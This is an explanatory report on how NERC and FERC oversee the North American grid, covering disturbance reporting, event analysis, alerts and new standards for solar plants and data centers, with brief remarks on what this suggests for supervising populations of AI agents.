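# How the North American grid learns from disturbances: NERC event analysis, reliability assessments and lessons for supervising AI agents

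## Who watches over the North American grid, and what they publish

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that writes and enforces technical rules for the bulk power system, which means the interconnected high-voltage lines and generators of North America, excluding local distribution. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, oversees it. NERC also studies disturbances on the grid, publishes lessons from them, measures how the grid performed in the past year and forecasts where electricity may run short. For most of this work it depends on information from the companies it polices. Since 2007, this has raised the problem that a company may not fully describe its own mistakes to a body that can fine it. Anyone supervising large numbers of AI systems belonging to different owners would face the same problem.

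### Why one utility's failure reaches its neighbours

The continent has three main grids, called interconnections: one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. Within each, power flows from generators to customers over every available path, dividing among the paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (roughly, their resistance to alternating current). Operators cannot direct it down a chosen line without equipment that is too expensive for general use. So when a line trips (disconnects automatically), its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines, whoever owns them. If one of those overloads and trips too, the rest carry even more.

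Operators guard against this with the "N-1 criterion". They run the system so that the loss of any single line or generator would leave everything else within its limits. Under NERC's policies in 2003, operators had 30 minutes after such a loss to make the system able to survive another. The criterion protects neighbouring systems only if every operator follows it and notices when their own system no longer meets it.

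The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) that at 15:05 that day the power system could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses. But the control-room alarm system at FirstEnergy, the local utility in Ohio, had failed about fifty minutes earlier, and in the hour after 15:05 three of the company's main lines touched trees that it had let grow too tall. Its operators did not understand what was happening. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy and its neighbours, also missed the danger because it was working from data that were not live.

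At 16:05:57 another line, Sammis-Star, tripped, and the failures began to spread in a different way. A protective relay disconnects a line when it measures the high current and low voltage typical of a short circuit. The relay on Sammis-Star measured both because the line was carrying more than its emergency rating, although there was no short circuit. The relay worked as designed. In the next five minutes thirteen other important lines tripped on relays with similar settings, and by 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. The blackout affected an area of about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Estimates of its cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

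The Task Force thought that if the lines had stayed in service for even another 15 minutes, operators might have recognised the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio to save the rest. That is a guess, but the investigators were certain that the relays greatly widened and sped up the collapse.

FirstEnergy contributed to this through ordinary neglect. The relays are a harder problem, because they worked as their owners had set them, but no one had coordinated the settings across the region. An inspector visiting any one of those companies might well have found nothing wrong. Québec connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily, and it stayed almost untouched. The drawback of these links is that they do not provide instant help when a generator fails.

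### From peer pressure to law

The electricity industry formed NERC in 1968, after the Northeast blackout of 1965. For almost forty years NERC could not compel anyone to do anything, and the system relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. A badly run utility endangered its neighbours, so they had a reason to press it to improve. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), by two FERC attorneys writing in their own names, traces how NERC moved beyond this voluntary system.

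Growing competition in the electricity business weakened that arrangement. In the late 1990s, a panel convened by NERC and a US Department of Energy task force both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. NERC and its allies drafted legislation that borrowed heavily from the way securities exchanges police their own members under federal oversight. Members of Congress put the language into several bills, but none passed.

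The case for mandatory compliance was easier to make after the blackout. NERC identified seven violations of its own standards, and the Task Force put mandatory compliance, with substantial penalties, ahead of all its other recommendations. It said only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted the start of this blackout". That caution seems right, because a power to fine would have been of little use where standards were unclear or missing. Some of the relevant standards were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could interpret them to cover inadequate practices, and NERC had no defined requirements for trimming trees.

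The Task Force also found that NERC had no effective process for tracking whether anyone carried out the recommendations of earlier disturbance reports. Under the voluntary system, the industry could investigate a failure well and still never make the recommended fixes. This is probably the best argument for giving the body that investigates failures some power to require fixes.

The Energy Policy Act, which became law on August 8, 2005, added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*. According to First and Faugust, the section copied NERC's draft language almost word for word. It allows FERC to certify a single "Electric Reliability Organization" to develop and enforce standards. Only NERC applied, and FERC certified it in July 2006 in its *Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization*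 (2006). In March 2007, FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed and left the other 24 pending until FERC had more information.

The rule took effect on June 18, 2007, according to FERC, although NERC's timeline gives June 4. From then on, a violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, ElectricNet reported in *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007).

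### Who does what

**FERC** supervises NERC. It approves a proposed standard or sends it back, and it can order NERC to submit one on a particular subject, but NERC does the drafting. It also approves NERC's budget and rules, reviews the penalties NERC imposes, and can penalise a company on its own initiative. FERC has no authority in Canada, where the authorities recognise NERC through their own arrangements.

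**NERC** develops the standards through a process in which industry representatives vote, and then enforces them. It also monitors the grid, trains and certifies personnel, and assesses future supply. It is governed by an independent board, as section 215 requires for certification. This requirement addresses the Task Force's finding that NERC lacked structural independence from the industry it represented. According to FERC's summary of the original application, the companies that supply final customers fund NERC in proportion to the energy they deliver. NERC is not a US government agency, although its rules are binding under federal law.

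**The six Regional Entities** handle most of the direct contact with companies. Each covers part of the continent under an agreement with NERC that FERC must approve. They audit companies, make spot checks, and receive self-reports, in which companies disclose possible violations of standards. They also review grid disturbances. There were originally eight Regional Entities, but two have dissolved.

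**Registered entities** are the companies and public bodies that must comply with NERC's standards. NERC registers each by function, such as generator owner or transmission operator, and each standard applies to particular functions. First and Faugust put the usual number of entities between 1,200 and 1,400. It recently rose above 1,800, after FERC pressed NERC to register inverter-based resources, which are solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics.

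Utilities and regional grid operators, not the supervising bodies, run the grid from their own control rooms. Reliability coordinators watch over wider areas and manage emergencies across them.

### Four questions put to the same companies

NERC's work on the state of the grid falls into four activities, which are easy to confuse because they often concern the same storm or power plant.

| Activity | Question it answers | What it produces |
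|---|---|---|
| Event analysis | What went wrong here? | An account of one disturbance, its causes and how to prevent a repeat |
| State of Reliability report | How did the whole system do? | An annual account of the previous year's performance |
| Reliability assessment | Where may supply fall short? | Forecasts for the coming summer or winter and for the next ten years |
| Compliance enforcement | Did a company break a rule? | A finding on one company, sometimes with a penalty |

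Event analysis, forecasting and enforcement have different legal bases. Event analysis is a voluntary procedure that NERC applies to disturbances above published thresholds. Forecasting is mandatory under *Reliability reports* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires NERC to assess the adequacy of supply at least once a year. Enforcement is based on section 215, which provides procedural protections, including notice and an opportunity for a hearing before any penalty.

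Winter Storm Fern, which crossed the eastern two-thirds of the United States in January 2026, illustrates all four kinds of work. NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told a House subcommittee that operators got through the storm without cutting off any customers, though they declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). About a million people did lose power because ice brought down local distribution lines, which are outside NERC's remit. In March, NERC, FERC and the Regional Entities were preparing a joint review of what went wrong, covering generator outages and the system's performance. An annual performance report would count the year's emergencies. NERC's ten-year forecast, published before the hearing, found that 13 of 23 areas face problems with adequate supply over the coming decade. Whether each generator followed the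 new cold-weather standards is a matter for enforcement.

These questions can have different answers, as the 2003 blackout shows. Contact with trees was the common cause of three major line failures, yet none of the seven violations that NERC identified concerned trees. The relays spread the collapse while operating according to their settings. Investigators who looked only for broken rules would have missed both the trees and the relays. A company can also violate a standard on a day when nothing fails.

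When NERC forecasts that a region may run short of power, it cannot enforce a remedy. Section 215 gives neither NERC nor FERC the power to order new power plants or lines, or to set binding standards for the adequacy of supply. NERC can publish the forecast and urge others to act. Robb spent much of his testimony asking Congress, state regulators and the industry for faster permits and a more careful pace of plant retirements.

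NERC and its Regional Entities carry out all four activities, drawing on the same companies each time. This gives the engineers who study a disturbance access to operating data that only the owners hold, and lets them pass what they learn to colleagues who write standards or prepare forecasts. During Fern, NERC's monitoring staff held several calls a day with the Regional Entities about fuel and system conditions, and sent daily updates to FERC and the Department of Energy.

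A frank account of what went wrong may also be evidence that somebody broke a rule. In 2003 the investigators could set out causes and violations in the same chapter, and NERC could not fine anyone for what they found. Since June 2007, a company that gives such an account could be fined for what it reveals. Companies therefore have an incentive to say less, though they don't necessarily act on it, and a company may also volunteer a violation in the hope of lenient treatment. Event analysis has to be designed with that incentive in mind.

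### Why compare the grid with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps with limited human direction. An agent ecosystem is a large population of agents, run by different parties, that affect one another, for instance by trading, exchanging messages or relying on the same software. An ecosystem supervisor would be a body that oversees risks arising across the whole population rather than inside any one system. Some people have proposed modeling such a body on NERC.

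The grid is a plausible place to look for guidance on supervising AI agents because it has many owners, no single operator, and failures that spread from one owner to another. In 2003 nearly 3,500 utility organizations made up the North American system, and about 140 separate control areas balanced it from minute to minute. Customers in New York lost power that year because of events that began in Ohio. The relays are perhaps the most suggestive detail, since agents might likewise each pass their owners' tests and still do damage together. The comparison is less certain beyond that. The engineers who investigated the blackout knew the physical laws that govern how power shifts between lines, but still warned that they might never completely prove their account of its last minutes. The routes by which agents can spread problems are much harder to list in advance, because they include anything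 from a shared document to a market price.

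## How a disturbance is reported, classified and analyzed

A company that has a serious disturbance may report it up to three times. EOP-004, a mandatory reliability standard, requires a quick notice to NERC, and a separate law requires a form for the US Department of Energy. NERC also invites the company to take part in voluntary analysis under its Event Analysis Process. The thresholds differ, so some disturbances call for all three reports and others for only one.

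### Two quick notices and a slow report

NERC's *RM17-12 Reliability Standard EOP-004-4* lists 16 types of event, from a suspicious device at a company's site to the sudden loss of a large amount of generation. Each type has a reporting threshold and a list of the companies that must report it. This version, which FERC approved in January 2018, clarified who must report and at what threshold, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *FERC Adopts Updated Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018).

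A company must send the notice within 24 hours of recognising that an event has met a threshold, or by 4 p.m. on the next business day if that is later. The very short form has spaces for contact details, the date and time, and whether the event began on the company's own system, to which the company can answer "unknown". The company then ticks a box for the type of event and may add a written description. The form has no question about the cause. A late notice violates the standard, and the violation becomes more serious with each further day of delay, reaching the top grade, "severe", when the company is more than 72 hours late or never reports.

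The Department of Energy's form is now called DOE-417, though much of the industry still uses the old name, OE-417. The department collects it under a 1974 law to follow emergencies as they develop, and may use it as a basis for investigating severe or repeated problems. The instructions in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* list 27 reporting criteria with several deadlines. A company has one hour to report an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW or more of firm load (demand that a utility has committed to serve) lasting over 15 minutes. It has six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer. Many of the remaining criteria come from EOP-004 and have the same deadline as NERC's notice. The company normally sends a final version within 72 hours, with a narrative and, where appropriate, the cause.

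Companies can use the department's form for both purposes. *Event Analysis & Reporting*, a guidance page from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six Regional Entities, confirms that both ReliabilityFirst and NERC will accept a copy in place of NERC's own form. But the department passes the form to NERC only if the company ticks a box allowing it. A utility that files with the department on time still breaks the reliability standard if it leaves the box empty and sends NERC nothing.

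The Event Analysis Process works much more slowly. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) describes notices under EOP-004 as "mandatory, immediate, and brief", and event analysis reports as "intentional, analytic, methodic, and detailed". It makes sense to keep the two separate because, on the first day, operators may know that 2,000 MW of generation has been lost without knowing why. If companies had to state the cause within 24 hours, they would probably guess, and might later feel they had to defend the guess. A notice without a cause is still useful because it shows NERC and the Regional Entities where to look. ReliabilityFirst has a staff member contact whoever sent the notice, and encourages the company to join the analysis.

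### The six steps of event analysis

Under version 4.0 of the process, which took effect on January 1, 2020, a company first assesses an event, proposes a category from 1 to 5 and notifies its Regional Entity. If the event crosses regional boundaries, NERC and the Regional Entities choose one of them to lead. After a storm, the company should concentrate on restoring power.

The second step is a planning meeting or call, if the Regional Entity or NERC thinks one is necessary. The participants confirm the category, decide how deeply to analyze the event, divide the work and set dates. The category guides the depth of the analysis, but the team may look harder at a small event if it expects valuable lessons from it.

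They also decide whether the event needs a data retention hold, an instruction to keep relevant records. Engineers reconstruct a disturbance from time-stamped measurements and logs, which a company may otherwise overwrite or discard in the normal course of business. For events in Category 3 or higher, the Regional Entity sends a formal notice of the hold if it or NERC considers one necessary. Federal regulations also oblige companies to produce data on request, even though the written analysis is voluntary.

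In the third step, the affected company writes a brief report for every event that meets a threshold. The Regional Entity reviews the report and forwards it to NERC.

The fourth step is a full event analysis report, which the process calls for after events of Category 3 and above. A company may also be asked to write one after a smaller event. The affected company may write the report alone, with other affected companies, or through members of a team set up at the planning meeting. The report gives the detailed sequence of events, their causes, the corrective actions and anything that went well. The Regional Entity again reviews it before NERC receives it. NERC's *Attributes of a Quality Event Analysis Report* (2015) advises writers to explain their charts and to include diagrams of smaller equipment that NERC's definitions normally exclude if readers need them to understand the event.

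The company may then draft a lesson learned for the rest of the industry, leaving out confidential information. Technical groups and NERC staff review the draft before publication. In the sixth step, NERC and the Regional Entity evaluate the reports and close the event, and the Regional Entity tells the company that it is closed.

NERC sets target dates for the brief report, the full report and the lesson. The Regional Entity can extend these dates case by case. They are much less strict than the 24-hour limit in EOP-004, where missing the deadline is itself a violation.

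A company usually writes the account of its own failure, which is an obvious weakness in this arrangement. It knows its equipment better than any outsider and can start at once, but it also chooses which facts to present, and the Regional Entity's reviewers start from those facts. Serious cases can be analyzed more independently. NERC's chief executive can decide that NERC itself should analyze an event. When a government authority opens a formal review with NERC, the authority and NERC's executives agree on the team, its leader and the scope.

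NERC and the Regional Entity close an event after reviewing the reports, and the process document does not require the company to finish its corrective actions first. As in the years before the 2003 blackout, a well-written report can still lead to no changes unless somebody follows it up outside this process.

### Sorting events by size

The five categories measure an event's effect on the grid. Several thresholds concern an "island", a part of the grid that separates from the rest and keeps running by itself. The main thresholds in version 4.0 are as follows.

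| Category | Load or generation lost | Size of island | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW or more of inverter-based output, interrupted by controls; a whole station of three or more generators producing 500–1,999 MW; 1,400–1,999 MW of generation in the Texas grid | 100–999 MW | One disturbance unexpectedly disconnects three or more major lines, generators or transformers; monitoring or control fails badly enough to hamper decisions for 30 minutes |
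| 2 | 300 MW or more of firm load for over 15 minutes | 1,000–4,999 MW | A nuclear plant loses all outside power; a control center loses its main and backup means of communication for 30 minutes; an emergency moves voltage at least 10% from normal for 15 minutes |
| 3 | 2,000 MW or more | 5,000–10,000 MW | Florida separates from the eastern grid without losing load |
| 4 | 5,001–9,999 MW | Over 10,000 MW | None |
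| 5 | 10,000 MW or more | None | None |

If an event fits several categories, the company uses the highest. An event counts even if a storm was its only cause. Four invented cases show how the categories work and how they relate to the two mandatory notices.

Suppose lightning strikes a transmission line and the voltage dips across a wide area. Nine scattered solar plants are producing 600 MW in total, and their control settings stop the output when voltage falls that far. Nothing at the plants has broken, and all nine return after a few minutes. This is a Category 1 event, because controls reacting to the state of the grid interrupted more than 500 MW of inverter-based output. But EOP-004-4 does not require a notice, because its threshold is a loss of 2,000 MW within one minute, or 1,400 MW in the Texas grid. The Department of Energy's criterion for a 500 MW loss from inverter-based resources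 does not apply either, because it covers only losses at a common point of interconnection that last more than 30 minutes.

If the screens in another control room freeze for 35 minutes and this significantly affects the operators' ability to make decisions, the event is also Category 1. If the operators have completely lost either monitoring or control, both mandatory notices are due as well. If they still receive measurements but have lost the software that estimates the grid's condition from them, only the voluntary process applies. An event can be Category 1 even if no line trips, so FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 would probably have qualified by itself, before any of the company's main lines had touched a tree.

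Now suppose a chain of equipment failures cuts off 3,000 MW of demand for two hours. This meets the lost-load thresholds for both Category 2 and Category 3, so the event is Category 3. The company has one hour to file with the Department of Energy and about a day to notify NERC. The process also calls for a full event analysis report, and a data retention hold is likely. If operators had cut off the same 3,000 MW on purpose to protect the rest of the system, both notices would still be mandatory, because they cover deliberate cuts of 100 MW or more. But the loss would not fit the wording of Category 3, which covers only unintended losses.

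Finally, a technician testing a relay finds that somebody wired it wrongly years ago. A nearby short circuit would have made it disconnect a healthy line, but none has happened. This meets no threshold. If the company reports it anyway, NERC records it as unqualified, or Category 0. The company can use the brief report template and draft a lesson for others, but it need not carry out an event analysis. Of the four cases, this near miss may well be the least disruptive to learn from, because other companies can check their own wiring before anything trips. It is also the one an outsider is least likely to discover, so the number of Category 0 reports depends heavily on how willing companies are to report, and NERC cannot easily count the near misses they keep to themselves.

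### From a sequence of events to a cause code

An analysis starts by establishing what happened, as a sequence of events. In the solar case, the engineers would align records from the transmission line and the nine plants to within a fraction of a second. They would see the lightning strike, then the voltage dip, the plants' response and the recovery.

They then ask why each step followed from the one before. Lightning is common, and the N-1 criterion already allows for the loss of one line, so the strike can't explain much. The plants stopped because of a control setting. The owners may have left the manufacturer's default in place, or the engineers who studied the plants before they connected may have used a computer model with a different setting, so the study showed no problem.

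In ordinary engineering usage, a root cause is the most basic cause whose removal would prevent a repeat, while a contributing cause made the event more likely or worse. Here the default setting could be the root cause and the faulty model a contributing one. One could also argue that the model was the root cause because a correct study would have caught any bad setting. Treating the setting as the root cause suggests sending a message to owners and the manufacturer, while treating the model as the root cause suggests changing how companies approve new plants.

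For more significant events, the affected company, NERC and the Regional Entity carry out this root cause analysis, according to *Event Analysis* by MRO, the Regional Entity for the upper Midwest and neighbouring parts of Canada. They then assign cause codes, standard labels for the causes they found. A code such as A4B1C01 has three parts, which narrow from a broad family of causes to a specific cause. Events can also have "attributes", which record notable features.

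NERC's *ERO Cause Code Assignment Process* (2020) shows the list of cause codes growing with experience. In February 2020 NERC added attributes for cyber security, wrongly wired protection systems, unintended relay actuation and faults that last longer than they should, along with a code for events that involve a company outside its register. Its staff also keep adding examples and possible corrective actions to existing codes. These additions are sensible because two competent analysts could easily code the same event differently, which would make comparisons across events less reliable.

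The codes let engineers compare events that look unrelated. If the nine solar plants have nine owners, each owner sees only one plant that stopped for a few minutes. But if three such disturbances occur in different states over two years and analysts give them all the same code, NERC's Event Analysis Subcommittee, which looks for trends, could see that a single default setting threatens the whole grid. NERC's *Project 2023-01 EOP-004 IBR Event Reporting DT Meeting Notes* (2025) describes the aim of event analysis similarly, as finding common modes of failure so that the industry can deal with them before they do serious damage. A trend may lead to an alert or support a change in the standards. MRO also uses trends to decide which risks to raise with companies in its region.

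A count of codes shows how often a cause appears among the events that companies reported and investigators analyzed, but not how common it is on the grid. Measuring that would require knowing how many similar plants ran without trouble. Larger events get more thorough analysis, so causes that mostly produce small events may be hard to see. A new kind of cause has no code of its own until somebody notices it and adds one.

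### How solar plants slipped under the thresholds

NERC has faced a problem similar to the 600 MW solar case. In November 2020, after several widespread losses of solar output, it published a report on a disturbance at San Fernando, with recommendations for the industry. A NERC subcommittee on inverter-based resources followed up on the report and found that EOP-004 did not capture events of this kind.

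NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) explains that the thresholds for lost generation are high and suit synchronous generators, the big rotating machines in conventional power plants. When a few of those trip, the loss can quickly pass 2,000 MW. Solar plants are typically smaller, and a voltage dip can make many of them cut their output together. Large disturbances of the type NERC had already studied would therefore not require a notice, so NERC had to rely on its voluntary process, which takes considerably longer to produce a report.

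The new version, EOP-004-5, adds a separate event type for losses from inverter-based resources. The operator that balances supply and demand in an area must compare the total output of these plants before and after a disturbance, using measurements it already receives, to find how much was lost within 30 seconds. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, outlines this method. Each interconnection has its own threshold.

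The drafters set a single threshold of 500 MW in the first draft. NERC's *EOP-004-5 Technical Rationale* (2023) records that they considered using a percentage of each area's inverter-based capacity instead (2% of 25,000 MW, for example, would also give 500 MW), but rejected it because operators would have to recalculate the figure as new plants opened. They also chose to count total output lost rather than the number of plants or units, because an operator can see the total almost immediately. Finding out which units failed takes longer than the deadline allows, so they left that to event analysis.

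Industry representatives voted on this draft in 2023, and 32% approved. At a meeting in April 2025, the drafting team replaced the single figure with 900 MW for the eastern grid, 800 MW for Texas, and 500 MW each for the west and Québec. In the second ballot, which ended in January 2026, 91% approved. The higher thresholds may have helped, though the team made other changes in response to comments.

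If the final text kept the April 2025 figures, the 600 MW event would require a notice in the west but not in the east or in Texas. This is defensible because the same loss disturbs a large grid less than a small one, and a mandatory notice takes a company time and exposes it to a violation if it misses the deadline. But the setting behind a 600 MW loss in the east may be just as dangerous as the same setting in the west, and more plants may share it next year. A threshold based on a loss's current effect on the grid may therefore be too high to catch problems that could have a larger effect later.

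The Department of Energy had meanwhile added its own 500 MW criterion to its form, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. This criterion is a poor substitute for the new standard because it suits a large plant, or a group behind one connection, that stays off for more than half an hour, whereas the events that worried NERC involve many plants reacting together. In April 2026 NERC's staff asked the department to align the form with EOP-004-5 so that companies could keep using one form for both. The department expected to begin the formal process that summer.

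NERC's board adopted EOP-004-5 on June 17, 2026, and NERC asked FERC to approve it on July 10. FERC had not yet issued an order when IESO published its summary on July 13. Slides from Texas RE, the Regional Entity for the Texas grid, say FERC approved it on June 26, but that is probably a mistake because NERC didn't file its petition until two weeks later. Unless FERC has acted since July, EOP-004-4 is still the binding version.

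More than five and a half years passed between the San Fernando report and the board's vote. Some of that delay led to wider agreement, and part of it surely arose because companies vote on the duties they will bear. The voluntary process adapted sooner. By January 2020 it had a 500 MW threshold for inverter-based resources, so NERC could ask for analyses of these events while the mandatory standard still did not cover them. Texas RE notes that this threshold is also up for review in 2026.

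Data centers may be creating a similar gap. Since 2022 NERC has analyzed many events in the eastern and Texas grids in which large computing loads disconnected and planning studies had not predicted the loss. Suppose that data centers with a combined demand of 1,500 MW switch to their own backup power for ten minutes. The loss is too short to meet the load thresholds in Category 2 and EOP-004-4, and too small to meet the one in Category 3. The new event type in EOP-004-5 covers only inverter-based resources. Unless the disturbance qualified in some other way, NERC would have to rely on a voluntary report.

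## From a lesson to an alert to a binding rule

Once NERC has closed an event, it can publish what it learned in several forms, from a short account that companies don't have to read to a binding rule that carries fines. Advice usually comes first. For years NERC has advised companies about solar plants that shut down after distant faults and power stations that freeze, and more recently about data centers that suddenly disconnect. It has since written or proposed binding rules on all three problems. These cases give some idea of how far companies act on advice alone.

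### What each document asks of a company

A lesson learned describes the causes and remedies of one event, while a reliability guideline recommends good practice for a whole subject. NERC's technical committees write the guidelines, and companies do not have to follow them. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026), a set of slides from Texas RE, outlines a draft guideline on bringing new inverter plants into service. The draft's topics include checking the plant as built and later testing its computer model against the plant's real behaviour.

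An alert goes directly to the registered entities it concerns, at one of three levels that NERC's Rules of Procedure define.

| Document | What it contains | Must the company reply? | Must the company act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson learned | Causes and remedies of one event | No | No |
| Reliability guideline | Recommended practice on a subject | No | No |
| Level 1 alert (advisory) | Information about a problem | No | No |
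| Level 2 alert (recommendation) | Specific actions for companies to consider | Yes, by a set date | It must consider the actions and report what it did |
| Level 3 alert (essential action) | Specific actions that NERC considers essential to reliability | Yes, by a set date | It must consider the actions and report what it did |
| Reliability standard | Binding requirements | It must keep evidence of compliance | Yes, and a violation can lead to a penalty |

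Levels 2 and 3 differ less than you would expect from their names. NERC's board must approve a Level 3 alert before it goes out, which gives it more weight, and NERC issued the first one in May 2023, on preparing for cold weather. But at either level, a company does not break a reliability standard by replying that it has not made the recommended changes. The replies are still useful because NERC can count how many companies have a problem and how many say they have fixed it, which it cannot do with a lesson learned.

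### A lesson with the names left out

One lesson learned, NERC's *Risks Posed by Firewall Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2019), describes a company whose firewalls kept restarting over about ten hours. Each restart interrupted communication between the control center and generating sites for less than five minutes. An outsider had exploited a known flaw in the firewalls' web interface, and the company stopped the restarts by testing and installing the manufacturer's update. The lesson advises other companies to keep up with such updates, expose as little equipment as possible to the internet and use several layers of defense.

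The lesson names neither the company nor the firewall's manufacturer. Later in 2019, the news outlet E&E News used documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to identify the company as sPower, a renewable energy developer in Utah. Like NERC's other lessons, this one carries a notice that it creates no new requirements.

Other utilities lose little by not knowing the company's name. The manufacturer's name matters more, since without it readers can't tell whether their own firewalls have the flaw. But printing it might have helped attackers find more targets. The lesson doesn't estimate how many other companies used the same equipment, and NERC did not ask readers to report whether they had checked. The lesson may have prompted dozens of companies to install the update, or none. Problems that NERC warned about and then saw again are better evidence of whether advice changes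 practice.

### Solar plants after the Blue Cut fire

In August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on several transmission lines. Relays cleared the faults normally, but solar plants in the area cut their output by about 1,200 MW. NERC's investigators found two main causes. Some inverters misread the distorted voltage as a collapse in the grid's frequency and tripped. Others stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below a set level, a response called momentary cessation.

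NERC published its report in June 2017, ten months after the fire, together with a Level 2 alert. It recommended that owners work with manufacturers to prevent the false frequency trips, and that inverters keep supplying current through brief voltage dips where the equipment allowed it.

Another wildfire, Canyon 2, tested this advice in October 2017. Solar plants again lost roughly 900 MW, but NERC found no more trips from misread frequency, because the manufacturer had added a short delay before its inverters tripped. This is fairly good evidence that advice can work quickly when the fault is specific and a manufacturer can correct it in many plants at once. Momentary cessation, which many manufacturers had built into inverters at plants with many owners, was harder to change. It was still widespread, and NERC issued another Level 2 alert in May 2018.

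MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* counts 13 events since 2016 in which inverter-based resources stopped producing after a disturbance. Two of them happened near Odessa, Texas. In 2021 plants there lost 1,148 MW, and their owners made changes to prevent a repeat. In 2022 the loss was 1,711 MW. Texas was adding solar plants rapidly, so more capacity was exposed to the second fault, and the loss could have grown even if every corrected plant had performed well. Still, owners who corrected only the causes found in 2021 had clearly not removed the danger.

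A binding rule, PRC-024, already governed the settings that disconnect generators when voltage or frequency goes out of range. MRO considers it of very limited use for inverters because it did not define how they should perform during a disturbance. A solar plant could stop supplying current without disconnecting. NERC opened a project to revise the standard in 2020, and in October 2023 FERC issued Order 901, which required NERC to write rules for inverters on data, models, studies and performance. According to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), Order 901 listed 12 NERC reports on how inverters had behaved in disturbances. Too few owners had changed their plants in response to these reports, but FERC now had the evidence it needed to require rules.

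NERC wrote three standards on the performance of inverter plants. PRC-028 requires equipment that records what a plant does in a disturbance. PRC-029 requires a plant to "ride through", meaning to stay connected and keep performing while voltage and frequency vary within set limits. PRC-030 requires owners to investigate when a plant loses output unexpectedly.

NERC's *Unexpected Inverter-Based Resource Event Mitigation*, the text of PRC-030, requires a plant's owner to investigate when the plant loses all its output, or when output changes within four seconds by at least 20 MW and at least 10% of the plant's rated capacity. Ordinary causes, such as passing clouds or a planned outage, are excluded. The owner has 90 days to find the root cause, decide whether the plant needs correcting and check whether its other plants have the same problem. If correction is needed, the owner has another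 60 days to write either a plan, which it must then carry out, or a technical justification for doing nothing.

In the earlier example of nine solar plants that stop after a lightning strike, PRC-030 would require each owner to analyze its own plant and carry out any correction it plans. NERC's voluntary process cannot require either step. But PRC-030 requires an owner to share its analysis only with grid operators who ask for it, and its plan with operators but not with other owners. Finding that all nine plants have the same default setting is therefore still left to event analysis.

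NERC's board adopted PRC-030 on October 8, 2024, a little over eight years after the Blue Cut fire. FERC approved PRC-029 in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable To Non-BES IBRs*. Many of the plants these standards were meant to cover had been too small for NERC to register. NERC planned to apply an initial set of standards from May 2026 to the owners of plants of at least 20 MVA (roughly 20 MW) that connect to the grid at 60 kV or more, and to apply the three new standards to them later. In August 2026, ten years after the fire, Texas RE was preparing companies for standards that take effect in 2026 and 2027, as Henry shows, and industry voters had just passed a revised version of PRC-029, the standard that addressed the fire most directly.

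### Data centers that switch themselves off

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia kept returning as equipment automatically tried to restore the line. Voltage at nearby data centers dipped six times in less than 90 seconds. Many of the centers had backup power systems that counted the dips. After the third dip within a minute, these systems moved the computers to on-site power, where they stayed until someone switched them back by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. MRO reports that frequency and voltage rose without endangering the grid, but operators had to lower the voltage manually.

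Each data center was protecting its own computers, and one doing so would hardly have affected the grid. The danger came from many using similar settings, much as relays with similar settings spread the 2003 blackout.

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published a review of the Virginia incident in January 2025. The task force's first white paper followed in July 2025 and a Level 2 alert in September, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. By July 2026 NERC had moved to a Level 3 alert. But an alert obliges only registered entities to reply, and data centers were not registered because the reliability rules treated them as ordinary customers. NERC could ask utilities what they knew about the data centers they supplied, but it could not make their owners explain the settings.

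On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file standards by December 31 for "computational loads," which include AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. NERC also had to file changes to its rules that would require the owners of these loads to register. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) explains that NERC already had its own plan, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gave. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) says FERC relied heavily on the problems NERC had already documented. NERC's studies had again helped bring about a rule before there was much sign that the companies at the center of the problem had changed their practice.

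Six days after the order, a fault occurred on the system of Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia. Relays cleared it as expected, and data centers then cut demand by roughly 3,800 MW, about two and a half times the loss in 2024. The larger loss shows that whatever owners had done voluntarily in two years had not kept pace with the growth in data centers. As with Odessa, some owners may still have improved their settings.

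NERC published revised drafts on August 19. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a consultancy's account of the changes, notes that the August version raised both thresholds and split the new registration between owners and operators. Henry describes three draft standards:

- CLO-001 would have planners study a new site before it connects. Owners would have to supply data for computer models, including the settings that make the site disconnect, and update the data at least every 13 months.
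- CLO-002 would require owners to obey grid operators' instructions, and operators on both sides to be able to speak to one another directly.
- CLO-003 would require recorders that show what happened at the site during a disturbance, and a process for setting its protective equipment.

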